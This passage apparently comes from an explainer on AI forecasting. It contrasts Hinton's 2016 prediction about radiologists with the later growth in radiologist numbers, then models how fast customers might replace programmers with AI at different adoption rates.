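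Even after models can do the work, customers may be slow to let them. AI Forecast Ledger includes a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. He also said that people should stop training for the job. But the number of radiologists in the US grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but notes that most also correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

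Suppose two forecasters agree that models will be able to serve small customers reliably in 2028. One expects half of the customers who still use programmers to switch each year, so half of all customers will have switched by 2029. The other expects only 15% of the remaining customers to switch each year, because the rest have contracts, habits or a programmer they trust. At that rate, it takes until 2032 for half to switch and until 2042 for nine in ten.
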